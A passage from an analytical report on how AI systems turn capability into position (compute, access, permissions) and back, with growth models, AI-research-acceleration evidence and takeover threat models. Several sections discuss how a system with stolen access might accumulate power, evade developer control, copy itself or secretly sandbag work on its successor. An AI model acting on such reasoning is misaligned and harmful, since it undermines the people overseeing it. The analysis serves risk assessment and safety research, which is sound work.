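A copy of the model on an isolated computer would not have these gains, so they depend on the system's situation. But how much a system can do with the same resources also depends on the model. When AISI raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, one recent model went from tasks of about 40 minutes to tasks of about four hours, while the best models went from two hours to 14. AISI therefore describes a model's capability as a curve of performance against compute, with the budget determining where on the curve the model operates.

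Withdrawing access reduces what a system can do, but the results it has already produced remain. OpenAI could switch off all 10,000 agents and still have the proof, and the attack on HAWK works for anyone who has the code. A few days of access can therefore be enough if the system needs only one result. A safety test should also use the largest budget the system could plausibly get. A test at 2.5 million tokens would find that the best of these models can do two-hour tasks, but anyone willing to pay for more tokens could have it doing 14-hour tasks the same day.

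## Can a system embedded in AI development produce more capable models?

AI systems already help developers build models more capable than the systems themselves, and at Anthropic they have probably helped speed up progress considerably. These gains last because training stores them in the model's parameters. But the gains usually go to a successor rather than to the system that did the work, and a shortage of computing power may limit their size.

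### Learning from users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, turns use into training data unusually quickly. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Cursor records whether programmers accept or reject each suggestion and uses this for reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Each round of training needs fresh data, because responses to an old version are a poor guide to how people will respond to a new one. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step, during which the model handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

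The model Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous version, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had far fewer to dismiss. The model seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion. A reward scheme could teach this. For example, if an accepted suggestion scored 3 points, a rejected one lost 1 and no suggestion scored 0, making a suggestion would gain points on average only when its chance of acceptance was above 25%.

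A rival with equally good engineers but no users could not train a model this way, so this is a clear case of position becoming capability. The case is narrow, though, because programmers accept or reject an edit within seconds, whereas the results of a business plan or a medical treatment may take months. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure, since a programmer may accept code that fails a week later.

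### Cheaper training

An AI system can also improve the process that produces models. AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, searches for better algorithms. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve's discoveries cut the training time of large language models by 1%. On a training run that costs $100 million, that would save $1 million, and the developer could save it again on later runs or spend it on more training. But halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of 1%, so improvements of this size matter only if they come often.

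Faster training code improves the developer's position but not any existing model. It can lead to a more capable model only once the developer trains a successor with it. Better chip designs work the same way but take longer to have an effect, because someone has to manufacture and install the chips first.

### How good are AI systems at research?

A system that could do research could make more than one kind of improvement. Research takes both skill at carrying out experiments and judgement about which ones to run, and researchers have measured the two separately.

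The best-known measure of the first is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' relevant experience, on average, to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that can be written as

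p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

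*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If a model with twice its rivals' horizon stopped improving, rivals improving at this rate would catch up in under four months.

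The trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The recent doublings are therefore more impressive than some of the early ones.

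Models do worse when a task calls for judgement. METR asked some models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI systems seem to do better at choosing and interpreting experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this on eight AI research tasks, in areas such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment, a second agent writes the code and runs it on one H100 chip, and the first model reads the results and decides what to try next. The second agent is the same in every run, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. A run ends after 40 hours of chip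 time or 120 hours overall. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a task, and the models are compared with the best human attempt at each task.

If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it typically needed about 17 hours to match the expert's 40-hour score. Each run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 is probably ahead of the experts, but it is unclear by how much. Only 24 experts were spread over the eight tasks, so the human standard was usually the best of about three people.

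The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends are possible if the last ten hours of a run add almost nothing to the score, because a model that is only slightly better overall will then pass the expert's final score many hours early. Models seem to be getting much more efficient with experiments, but their final results are improving more slowly.

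None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did the human experts' submissions. About 92% of the experts' submissions followed standard recipes or combined published methods, and the rest modified an existing method. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for a really new idea to produce better results.

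A greater worry is that the tasks give clear, quick feedback. The researchers hid the scoring method on four of them, which made those tasks more like normal research, and the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The strongest human experts also repeated experiments to check whether an improvement was noise, which the models rarely did.

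### Is AI speeding up AI development?

Results inside AI companies are uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that in November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

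If agents complete 46% of tasks in that range, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work should be around three hours, far below the 27 hours in METR's tests. The gap is wider at 80% success, where Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measures internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

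Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the tasks. METR's are self-contained and a program can usually score them, while a company's tasks depend on earlier conversations, unfamiliar code and what a colleague really wanted. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to requests that no agent could complete. If one request in four were impossible or too vague to act on, even a perfect agent would succeed only 75% of the time and have no 80% horizon. METR's figure is the better guide to what a model can do with a clear assignment, and the internal figures to how much help it gives today.

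The most direct attempt to measure the effect on AI progress is a METR study of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data, training compute, staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) bases its 1.9-fold figure on AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. The estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the method of analysis, and it falls to 1.4-fold when models from other companies are included.

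METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. That would mean AI, which was barely contributing to research two years earlier, has raised the pace by about 70% if the true acceleration is 1.9-fold, or by about 30% if it is 1.4-fold.

The cause is harder to establish than the acceleration. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, when AI systems were doing little research of their own. A good new training method can therefore speed up progress without much help from AI. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment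 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Does limited compute cap the gain?

AI research needs experiments as well as researchers. If a company gets ten times as much research labour from AI but no more chips, most of the new ideas may have to wait for an experiment. Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

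output = (aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ)^(1/r)

K is the compute available for research, L is research labour (human or AI), and a is the weight on compute. The number r sets how easily labour can replace compute. The table holds compute at K = 1 and uses a = 0.5, so output starts at 1.

| Research labour (L) | Output if r = −1 | Output if r = −0.25 | Output if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
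| 100 | 1.98 | 5.3 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | No ceiling |

When r is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and compute alone sets the ceiling on output. With r = −1, even an infinite number of researchers could only double output. When r is positive, the labour term keeps growing and there is no ceiling. In the middle column, compute limits research, but the ceiling is 16 times the original output. People who agree that compute is a bottleneck can therefore still disagree about whether it will matter soon.

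Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, using the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have shifted heavily towards compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r), is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to staff rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. A value above 1 means r is positive.

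The first estimate was σ = 2.58, or r of about 0.6, which implies no ceiling. The second model replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models, and gave σ = −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

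The two estimates differ because leading AI models grew so quickly. Each unit of compute got cheaper, but an experiment at the scale of those models got more expensive, even relative to wages. Which estimate to believe depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 annual observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. The data also end before AI systems did much of the research, so they show how well human researchers replaced compute.

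Later theoretical work has added other possible bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers shortages of human labour, of compute for running AI researchers and of compute for training the models they design. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out experiments and focuses on the tasks that only people can do. Waiting for a few human decisions could delay even a company with plenty of chips. In the paper's model, better technology yields more AI research per unit of compute and reduces the share of work left to people.

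Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, thinks the Anthropic study has already ruled out the most severe compute bottleneck. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson argues that labour growth has accelerated while compute growth has not, so a strong bottleneck should have prevented most of the speed-up. Davidson always considered a later bottleneck more plausible and does not think this evidence rules one out.

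The CES formula supports the second point better than the first. With the weights in the table and r = −1, a 1.9-fold increase in output would take 19 times as much labour. That looks implausible, so the severe bottleneck is unlikely if the 1.9 figure is right. But a 1.4-fold increase, METR's estimate with other companies' models included, would take only 2.3 times as much labour, so if that figure is right, the severe bottleneck is quite possible. A smaller weight on compute would also raise the ceiling on output.

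It is even harder to tell whether a later ceiling exists. A 1.9-fold increase would take 4.1 times as much labour if r = −0.25, which implies a ceiling, and 3.1 times as much if r = 0.5, which does not. Nobody can measure the effective labour of thousands of AI agents precisely enough to distinguish these cases.

TasteVal is more informative about how labour might replace compute. A researcher with a multiplier of 2.3 gets as much from one chip as the expert would from a chip 2.3 times as fast. More thinking between experiments may help too. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 think longer while waiting for results, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38% at 53% higher cost, though the confidence interval includes no gain. If such results carry over to large experiments, compute limits progress less than the number of chips suggests. They may not carry over, because every TasteVal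 task fits on one chip, and Davidson points out that some algorithms may work only at large scale. Small experiments would not reveal those algorithms, however clever the researcher.

Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if it did not keep accelerating.

### Who gains from a better successor?

Cursor's new Tab model replaced the old one without making it any more capable. In general, a system that helps to build its successor gains no capability itself. It may gain position for a while, if good work persuades the developer to give it more compute and wider permissions, but the developer will probably transfer these to the successor once it is ready.

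The successor also may not share the older system's goals, since changing the training data or rewards can change a model's behaviour as well as its skill. For example, Mythos 5.1 attacked far less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's simulations, though it may have suspected it was being tested. A system that cared about its own goals would therefore have to worry about the successor it was helping to create. The economist Joshua Gans has argued that an AI faces a control problem of its own.

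The developer benefits most clearly, since it owns both models and decides what to train and release. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, but they base these decisions partly on work that AI systems have done. An agent that selects training data, writes the training code and reports on the results can influence its successor even if a person approves every step. Its influence depends on how closely people check its work, and checking gets harder as the volume grows. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

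A system could avoid the developer's control by training a model on its own. At October's rental prices, the 40 chip-hours in a TasteVal run would cost about $110, so anyone with a modest budget could fine-tune a small open-weight model. Training a leading model takes vastly more compute, and a system could hardly steal and use that much without someone noticing. For now, it would have to train such a model inside a company that already has the chips, where people are watching and can stop the run.

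## What happens when capability and position feed each other?

If capability brings position and position brings capability, each round of gains can help produce the next. Both keep growing if the system gains them faster than it loses them. How long a system keeps its position can therefore determine whether its capability and position keep growing or shrink. The loop is easiest to study in AI research, where the best available estimate is that it is getting stronger but does not yet sustain itself.

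The most familiar version of the loop is financial. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that do business with each other, use the profits to buy computing power and so become more capable. It cites evidence that more capable agents already negotiate significantly better terms with other agents. Better terms have not yet been enough to start the loop, because agents that have run real businesses have mostly lost money, leaving them no profits to reinvest.

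### The simplest model

Let C be a system's lead in capability over its rivals and P its position. Suppose that they change over time as follows:

dC/dt = aP − mC

dP/dt = bC − eP

Here a is the rate at which position yields capability, and b is the rate at which capability yields position. Rivals close the lead at rate m, and the system loses position at rate e. All the values below are monthly and invented for illustration.

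Both quantities grow only if a × b is greater than m × e. If capability stays fixed at one unit, position rises until its losses match its gains, at b/e units. In the same way, one unit of position can support a/m units of capability. Over one full loop, one unit of capability therefore supports (a × b)/(m × e) units of capability. If that number is above 1, the loop more than replaces what the system loses.

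With a = 0.3, b = 0.2, m = 0.1 and e = 0.5, the number is 1.2, so capability and position both grow. They do so slowly, doubling in about 43 months. If e falls to 0.25, they double in about 8.5 months. If e rises to 0.7, the number drops to 0.86 and both shrink, halving about every 55 months. The long-run growth rate is

g = ½ [√((m − e)² + 4ab) − (m + e)]

At e = 0.7 the system keeps a piece of position for about six weeks on average, and at e = 0.25 for four months. The extra two and a half months turn a slow decline into rapid growth. A system that lost its access after two and a half days, as the agents at Hugging Face did, would have a loss rate of about 12 a month, which is 20 times the highest rate at which this loop could sustain itself.

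Position can also lead to more position without added capability. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of reputation. Agents with good reputations attract more business, which brings more good reviews, regardless of the quality of their work. In the model, this lowers e, the loss rate for position. If a system loses half its position each month but regains a fifth of the original amount through reputation, e is 0.3 rather than 0.5. Capability that directly produces more capability likewise lowers m, the loss rate for capability. If either rate falls below zero, that quantity grows even without the loop.

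Nobody has measured a, b, m and e for an AI system, but economists have tried to estimate a related loop in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses elasticities, the percentage by which an output changes when an input changes by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one low elasticity weakens the whole loop. AI progress would keep accelerating without extra staff or training compute if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation based on reports of how much AI helps engineers gives about 9% for the period since coding agents appeared. That figure seems to be rising, but it would have to increase by another two-thirds to reach 15%.

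The 9% estimate leaves out money. AI companies with better models already earn more, buy more chips and collect more data. The estimate therefore understates the feedback loop for a company as a whole, although the part of the loop that runs through money is slower.

### What is a head start worth?

At e = 0.5, suppose one system starts with one unit of capability and no position, and another starts with one unit of position and no capability. After a year, the first has 0.99 units of capability and 0.38 of position, while the second has 0.58 and 0.22. Both then have about 39 units of position for every 100 of capability. The model settles at this ratio from any starting point, and most of the adjustment happens within six months.

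The starting amounts still determine the scale. The system that began with capability ends up about 1.7 times as large as the other, and it keeps that advantage as long as the rates stay the same. In the long run, one unit of initial position has the same effect as (g + m)/b units of initial capability, or about 0.58 here.

| Loss rate of position (e) | What happens to both | Settled ratio of position to capability | Value of one unit of initial position, in units of initial capability |
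|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Double in 8.5 months | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | Double in 43 months | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | Neither grow nor shrink | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | Halve in 55 months | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Halving the loss rate from 0.5 to 0.25 makes a unit of initial position worth over 50% more, because the system has longer to convert it into capability before losing it. A permission that an operator reviews every week is worth much less to a system than the same permission would be if nobody reviewed it. Position is worth less than capability in every row, but this means little because the units are arbitrary.

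### What the model leaves out

Real conversions are more complicated than the simple model. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) splits position into compute, data, energy and capital, and lets the growth of each depend on the others, on capability and on policy. Such a model can accommodate almost anything, but it is hard to solve without knowing what to put in. Changing one feature of the simple model at a time is more useful here.

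*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) considers agents that try to obtain the means to run more agents. If each works alone, the group grows or shrinks at a rate that does not depend on its size, as in the simple model. If the agents work together and larger groups succeed more often, there can be a critical size that a group must exceed to grow, and smaller groups die out. In one invented example, a group of 16 shrinks while a group of more than about 463 grows, although the individual agents are no more capable.

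A safety test on a small group of agents could therefore wrongly suggest that a larger group is safe. According to Crawley and Tanaka, OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, whereas it used about 10,000 on the Navier–Stokes problem. But their model assumes that a large group loses the same share of its members as a small one. Large groups are probably easier to notice, so they may lose a larger share. If that share rises quickly enough with size, no group would take off, however large.

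**Delays.** A new data centre or a newly trained model takes months to produce anything. Suppose that at e = 0.25, position yields capability only after six months. The condition for growth stays the same, but the doubling time rises from 8.5 months to about 14. The delay matters much more if the system has to keep its position for the whole six months to gain anything from it, as it would with a long training run. Only 22% of its position would last that long, and the loop would shrink. With stolen access, the conversions most likely to work are therefore those that produce results within days.

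The more of something a system has, the less it usually gains from an extra unit. In the calibration used by *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an analysis of how countries could verify limits on AI, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. If position yields capability in the same way, a√P replaces aP and growth eventually stops. Position settles at (ab/me)² units, which is 1.44 at e = 0.5 and 5.76 at e = 0.25. The starting amounts then have no lasting effect, and a lower loss rate raises the final level of position rather than its growth rate.

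AI progress can accelerate despite diminishing returns to compute. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, more capable models make each unit of compute more productive, up to ten times as productive by the end. With no restraint, the first half of the path from automated coding to AI that outperforms top human scientists takes about 15 months, and the second half takes about three.

The gains can also come in spurts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers the case where training depends on two processes and AI can improve only one of them. If each uses half the compute, even perfecting the first can at most halve the total. Progress would look like a takeoff until the second process used nearly all the compute.

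**Sudden losses.** In the simple model, a system loses a steady share of its position each month. A system that someone discovers may instead lose everything in an afternoon. With losses like these, average holdings can grow even though almost every system fails. Suppose a system's holdings grow by 20% a month, but it has a 10% chance each month of losing them all. On average, holdings grow by 8% a month and are about 6.3 times as large after two years. By then, about 92% of such systems have lost everything, and the rest have about 80 times what they started with.

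**Opponents.** People respond to a system that is gaining position. Suppose each unit of position makes its owner more conspicuous and adds 0.05 to its loss rate, e. Growth stops when e reaches the break-even point of 0.6, so a system that starts with e = 0.25 stops at seven units, and one that starts at 0.5 stops at two. A system that can avoid provoking a response can grow further, which is one reason granted position can be worth more than taken position.

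Rivals can also respond to each other destructively. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as two players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. In the model, both economies would grow most if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. In terms of the loop, each side raises the other's loss rates, so both can lose ground even while their conversion rates improve.

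### How much would a system choose to take?

The two-variable model also leaves out choice, since the system converts capability into position and position into capability at fixed rates, whether or not doing so is worthwhile. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) treats the pursuit of power as an investment decision. Its example is Bostrom's paperclip maker, an AI system whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maker operates in what economists call a jungle economy, where the stronger can take everything from the weaker.

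People are ranked by strength, s, from 0 to 1, and f(s) is the amount of resources that people of strength s hold. The AI starts with no strength and no resources. Raising its strength to y costs c(y), after which it can take whatever everyone weaker than y owns. It therefore chooses y to maximise

∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

The AI takes everything if f(s) > c′(s) for every s, meaning that the next person up always has more resources than the AI must use to become strong enough to take them. If the resources needed for extra strength rise at least as fast as people's holdings do, checking this condition for the strongest person is enough.

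Suppose everyone holds the same amount, so that f(s) = 1 and all resources add up to 1. If building strength s uses 0.4s² of resources, adding more strength uses them at a rate of 0.8s, which is always less than 1. The AI takes everything and has 0.6 left after building its strength. If building strength s uses 0.6s², the rate is 1.2s, which reaches 1 at s = 0.83. The AI stops there and leaves the strongest sixth of people alone, because taking their 0.17 of the resources would use 0.18.

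The result also depends on who owns what. If stronger people own more, with f(s) = 2s, the total is still 1, but the AI takes everything even at the higher cost, because the strongest people now own enough to be worth taking from.

The AI has nothing to spend at the start, so the cost of starting, c(0), must be zero. Gans notes that philosophers usually suppose a system would get past this stage by persuading people or trading services with them. Suppose instead that strength costs 0.4s² plus an entry fee of 0.1. Taking everything would leave the AI with 0.5 after costs, but it can never begin because it cannot cover the fee. A loan of 0.1 would remove the only obstacle, which makes small grants to untested systems riskier than their size suggests.

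The model makes other assumptions that favor the AI. The weak cannot band together, and once the AI is strong enough, it loses nothing by taking things and keeps whatever it takes. In real life, a company that loses data to a thief can call the police, warn other companies and change its passwords. If even the weakest victims can call on strong allies, the AI loses a lot by taking the first step. The useful part of the model is its comparison of what the AI would gain and lose by taking the next step, which would still apply if the losses were more realistic.

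### Would such a system build a power-seeking helper?

Gans then argues that the AI might never start. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in that. The paperclip maker would therefore have to build a helper whose goal is power.

If a paperclip-making AI built a power-seeking helper, it would face the problem that people face with AI. The helper would be stronger than its maker, have different goals, and want more resources than its maker controls. It could take everything the paperclip maker owned and use it to gain more power. Since some paperclips are better than none, the paperclip maker would not build it. It would instead build a research helper, because a helper without power cannot seize anything, and the research helper would refuse to build a power-seeker for the same reason.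 The paperclip maker could then get resources only through voluntary trade, and people would be no worse off for its existence.

The argument's first two assumptions look wrong for current systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could already take over computers using the same general skills that make a model good at programming, so they did not have to build a specialist to do it. A system that can gain power without creating anything new faces only the earlier calculation of whether seeking power is worthwhile. Gans acknowledges that the conclusion fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals.

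The maker might also give its helper a better goal, such as collecting resources and handing them over. Gans replies that the helper could never be sure it had collected enough, so it would keep going rather than let anyone switch it off. That argument assumes the helper pursues its goal without limit. The simplest alternative is for the system to use copies of itself. Whether copies would cooperate depends on exactly what they want. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, points out that an identical copy is a competitor if the AI values only the paperclips it makes itself, but an ally if it values paperclips whoever makes them.

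Salib considers Gans's assumptions highly debatable and offers a broader argument without them. The risk that a successor will have different goals also arises when a system rewrites its own code. A system that changed itself and lost its old goals would have no wish to go back, as Salib adds in reply to readers who objected that a system need not fear itself. What happens depends on the order in which three abilities appear:

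- A system that can improve itself before it can recognise the danger may go ahead blindly.
- A system that recognises the danger but cannot control an improved version has reason to stop.
- A system that can make an improved version share its goals can go ahead safely, from its own point of view.

Salib thinks the second case is the most likely, and that progress would therefore level off for a while around human level if the decision were up to AI systems. So far developers have made that decision, and they use AI systems to help build the next ones. A reluctant system would have to refuse the work or secretly do it badly. Refusing would achieve little if the developer could use another model instead. Salib answers that AI systems may be better than people at cooperating to avoid an arms race, but one capable system that did not cooperate could restart it.

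Gans's result helps explain why a system might hesitate, but it is less useful as a safeguard. It applies most strongly to creating a much more capable successor with unpredictable goals. It gives a system no reason to avoid asking for more compute, running more copies or keeping a password.

### When does an early lead become permanent?

The same mathematics appears in work on competition between countries. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) examines when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns into lasting economic dominance. AGI here means AI that can do any work people can do. The competitors are two economies, with their firms and governments, and the position belongs to them rather than to any AI system.

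The model follows the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in how much hardware they have. Better AI leads to wider use, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI. Meanwhile the follower copies the leader's technology, and the leader starts to run out of new uses. When hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, the gaps widen if

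βρ > λₓλ_z

where β is how fast use improves quality, ρ is how fast quality expands use, and the two λ terms are the rates at which the gaps would change by themselves. When both gaps would close without the loop, this is the condition ab > me with different letters.

The leader can pull away in two other ways. One is an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up AI research so much that the quality gap widens by itself. In the simple model, m is then negative, and no loss of position can stop the growth. The other applies when hardware limits how widely a country can use AI. A richer leader can build more hardware, use more AI, learn from it and become richer still, so a shortage of chips can protect its lead.

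Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. In about 21% of them, the follower caught up. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which would take a difference in growth of about 26 percentage points a year. In the remaining 28% or so, the gap widened slowly, and the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

The length of the initial head start had little effect on whether the gap eventually closed. With fast investment, the follower caught up in about a fifth of simulations, whether the head start lasted three months or two years. A longer head start did raise the share of simulations with a 100-fold gap, from 46% to 62%. This matches the two-variable model, in which the direction of the outcome depends on the rates and the starting amounts affect only its scale.

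Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion. Of the rest, 80 reached it through reinvestment in hardware and only two through the loop between quality and use alone. That loop often started the divergence, but use of AI then grew until a hardware shortage limited it. A loop between capability and position may therefore need to include hardware to continue for decades.

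These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities of real events. Sytsma let the rate at which the quality gap changes by itself range from −0.3 to 0.5 a year, so about five in eight simulations had an intelligence explosion built in. The strengths of β and ρ ranged from 0 to 1 because there is no evidence to estimate them from. The simulations are more useful for showing what distinguishes the outcomes than for estimating how likely each one is.

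They also show how much harder it becomes to intervene. Sytsma took the cases that ended in a 100-fold gap and let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. The table shows how often a medium-strength response kept the gap below 100-fold.

| Response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the leader's research and its hardware growth | 6% | 67% |
| Limit the spread of the leader's AI in other markets | 0.6% | 14% |

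The first response works better because it weakens several links in the loop at once. At full strength, it prevented 93% of the extreme outcomes without an intelligence explosion, but only 12% of those with one. The right-hand column covers only about 80 simulations, so the exact figures matter less than the large difference between columns. Starting earlier also helped, as a strong response near the beginning prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes with an intelligence explosion.

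The report assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that the rates never change. The second assumption matters more here. Sytsma notes that if the follower caught up faster as the gap widened, the gap would grow very large but stay finite. History gives some reason to expect faster catch-up. An accompanying post, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, describes how Britain lost its monopoly on machinery and the United States its dominance in semiconductors as others copied them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost.

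But copying a model does not give the follower the chips to run it or the businesses to use it, so a country can catch up in technology while falling further behind in income. The report also assumes that AI systems do what their operators intend. If they did not, the systems the leader relied on could in practice hold some of its apparent position, and counting each country's chips and income would not reveal this.

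## Does the distinction between capability and position survive over long horizons?

The further ahead we look, the less we can predict a system's mix of capability and position from its current mix. The distinction is still useful because people measure and limit the two differently, and because systems often lose their position before they have time to convert it into anything.

### The argument that the distinction disappears

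The argument against the distinction rests on three claims. A system can turn capability into position and position into capability, it can do so quickly compared with the period we care about, and the losses along the way do not stop it. If all three are true, a skilled system with no access and a mediocre one with wide access will have much the same mix of capability and position years later.

Capability can clearly become position, since AI agents have broken into real companies and owners have given agents shops to run. Position turns into capability less readily, because the gains from extra compute are temporary and the gains from training usually go to a successor. The claim that each can become the other is much closer to the truth for AI companies than for individual systems, because a company owns the money, the chips and every model in the series.

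The speed of conversion varies enormously, so the argument may hold over one horizon and fail over another.

| Horizon | What can happen in that time | Does the starting mix still matter? |
|---|---|---|
| A day | A skilled system breaks into a company, or uses extra compute to solve a hard problem | Yes, except for systems that are good at hacking |
| A few weeks | A system earns standing permission for low-risk work, or a developer retrains a narrow model on user data | Yes, for most systems |
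| A year or two | A company turns revenue and chips into much better models | Less for the company, still a lot for a single model |
| Decades | Institutions give AI systems authority over hospitals and power grids | Probably very little |

The claim about losses is the weakest of the three. Suppose an intruder keeps access for two and a half days on average, as the agents at Hugging Face did, and is equally likely to lose it at any moment. Its chance of keeping the access is 67% for a day, 6% for a week and about six in a million for a month. It could finish a short job, but not a long training run. A system whose owner lets it keep a permission for two years on average would have a 78% chance of keeping it for six months. Losses therefore stop most conversions that start from stolen access, but not those that start from granted access.

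A system that could keep copying itself to new machines would be much harder to stop. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) rated the evidence for this ability as "speculative" because the two studies it found pointed in opposite directions. But the paper covered only systems available up to mid-2025, and the leading models in Palisade Research's 2026 tests copied themselves successfully 81% of the time. Those tests did not show that the copies could survive for long against people trying to remove them.

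Even if all three claims are true, the amounts of capability and position a system starts with can still matter after the starting ratio between them no longer does. In the simple growth model, every system settles at the same ratio of position to capability, but a system that starts with more of both stays ahead.

### Why conversion is slow and wasteful

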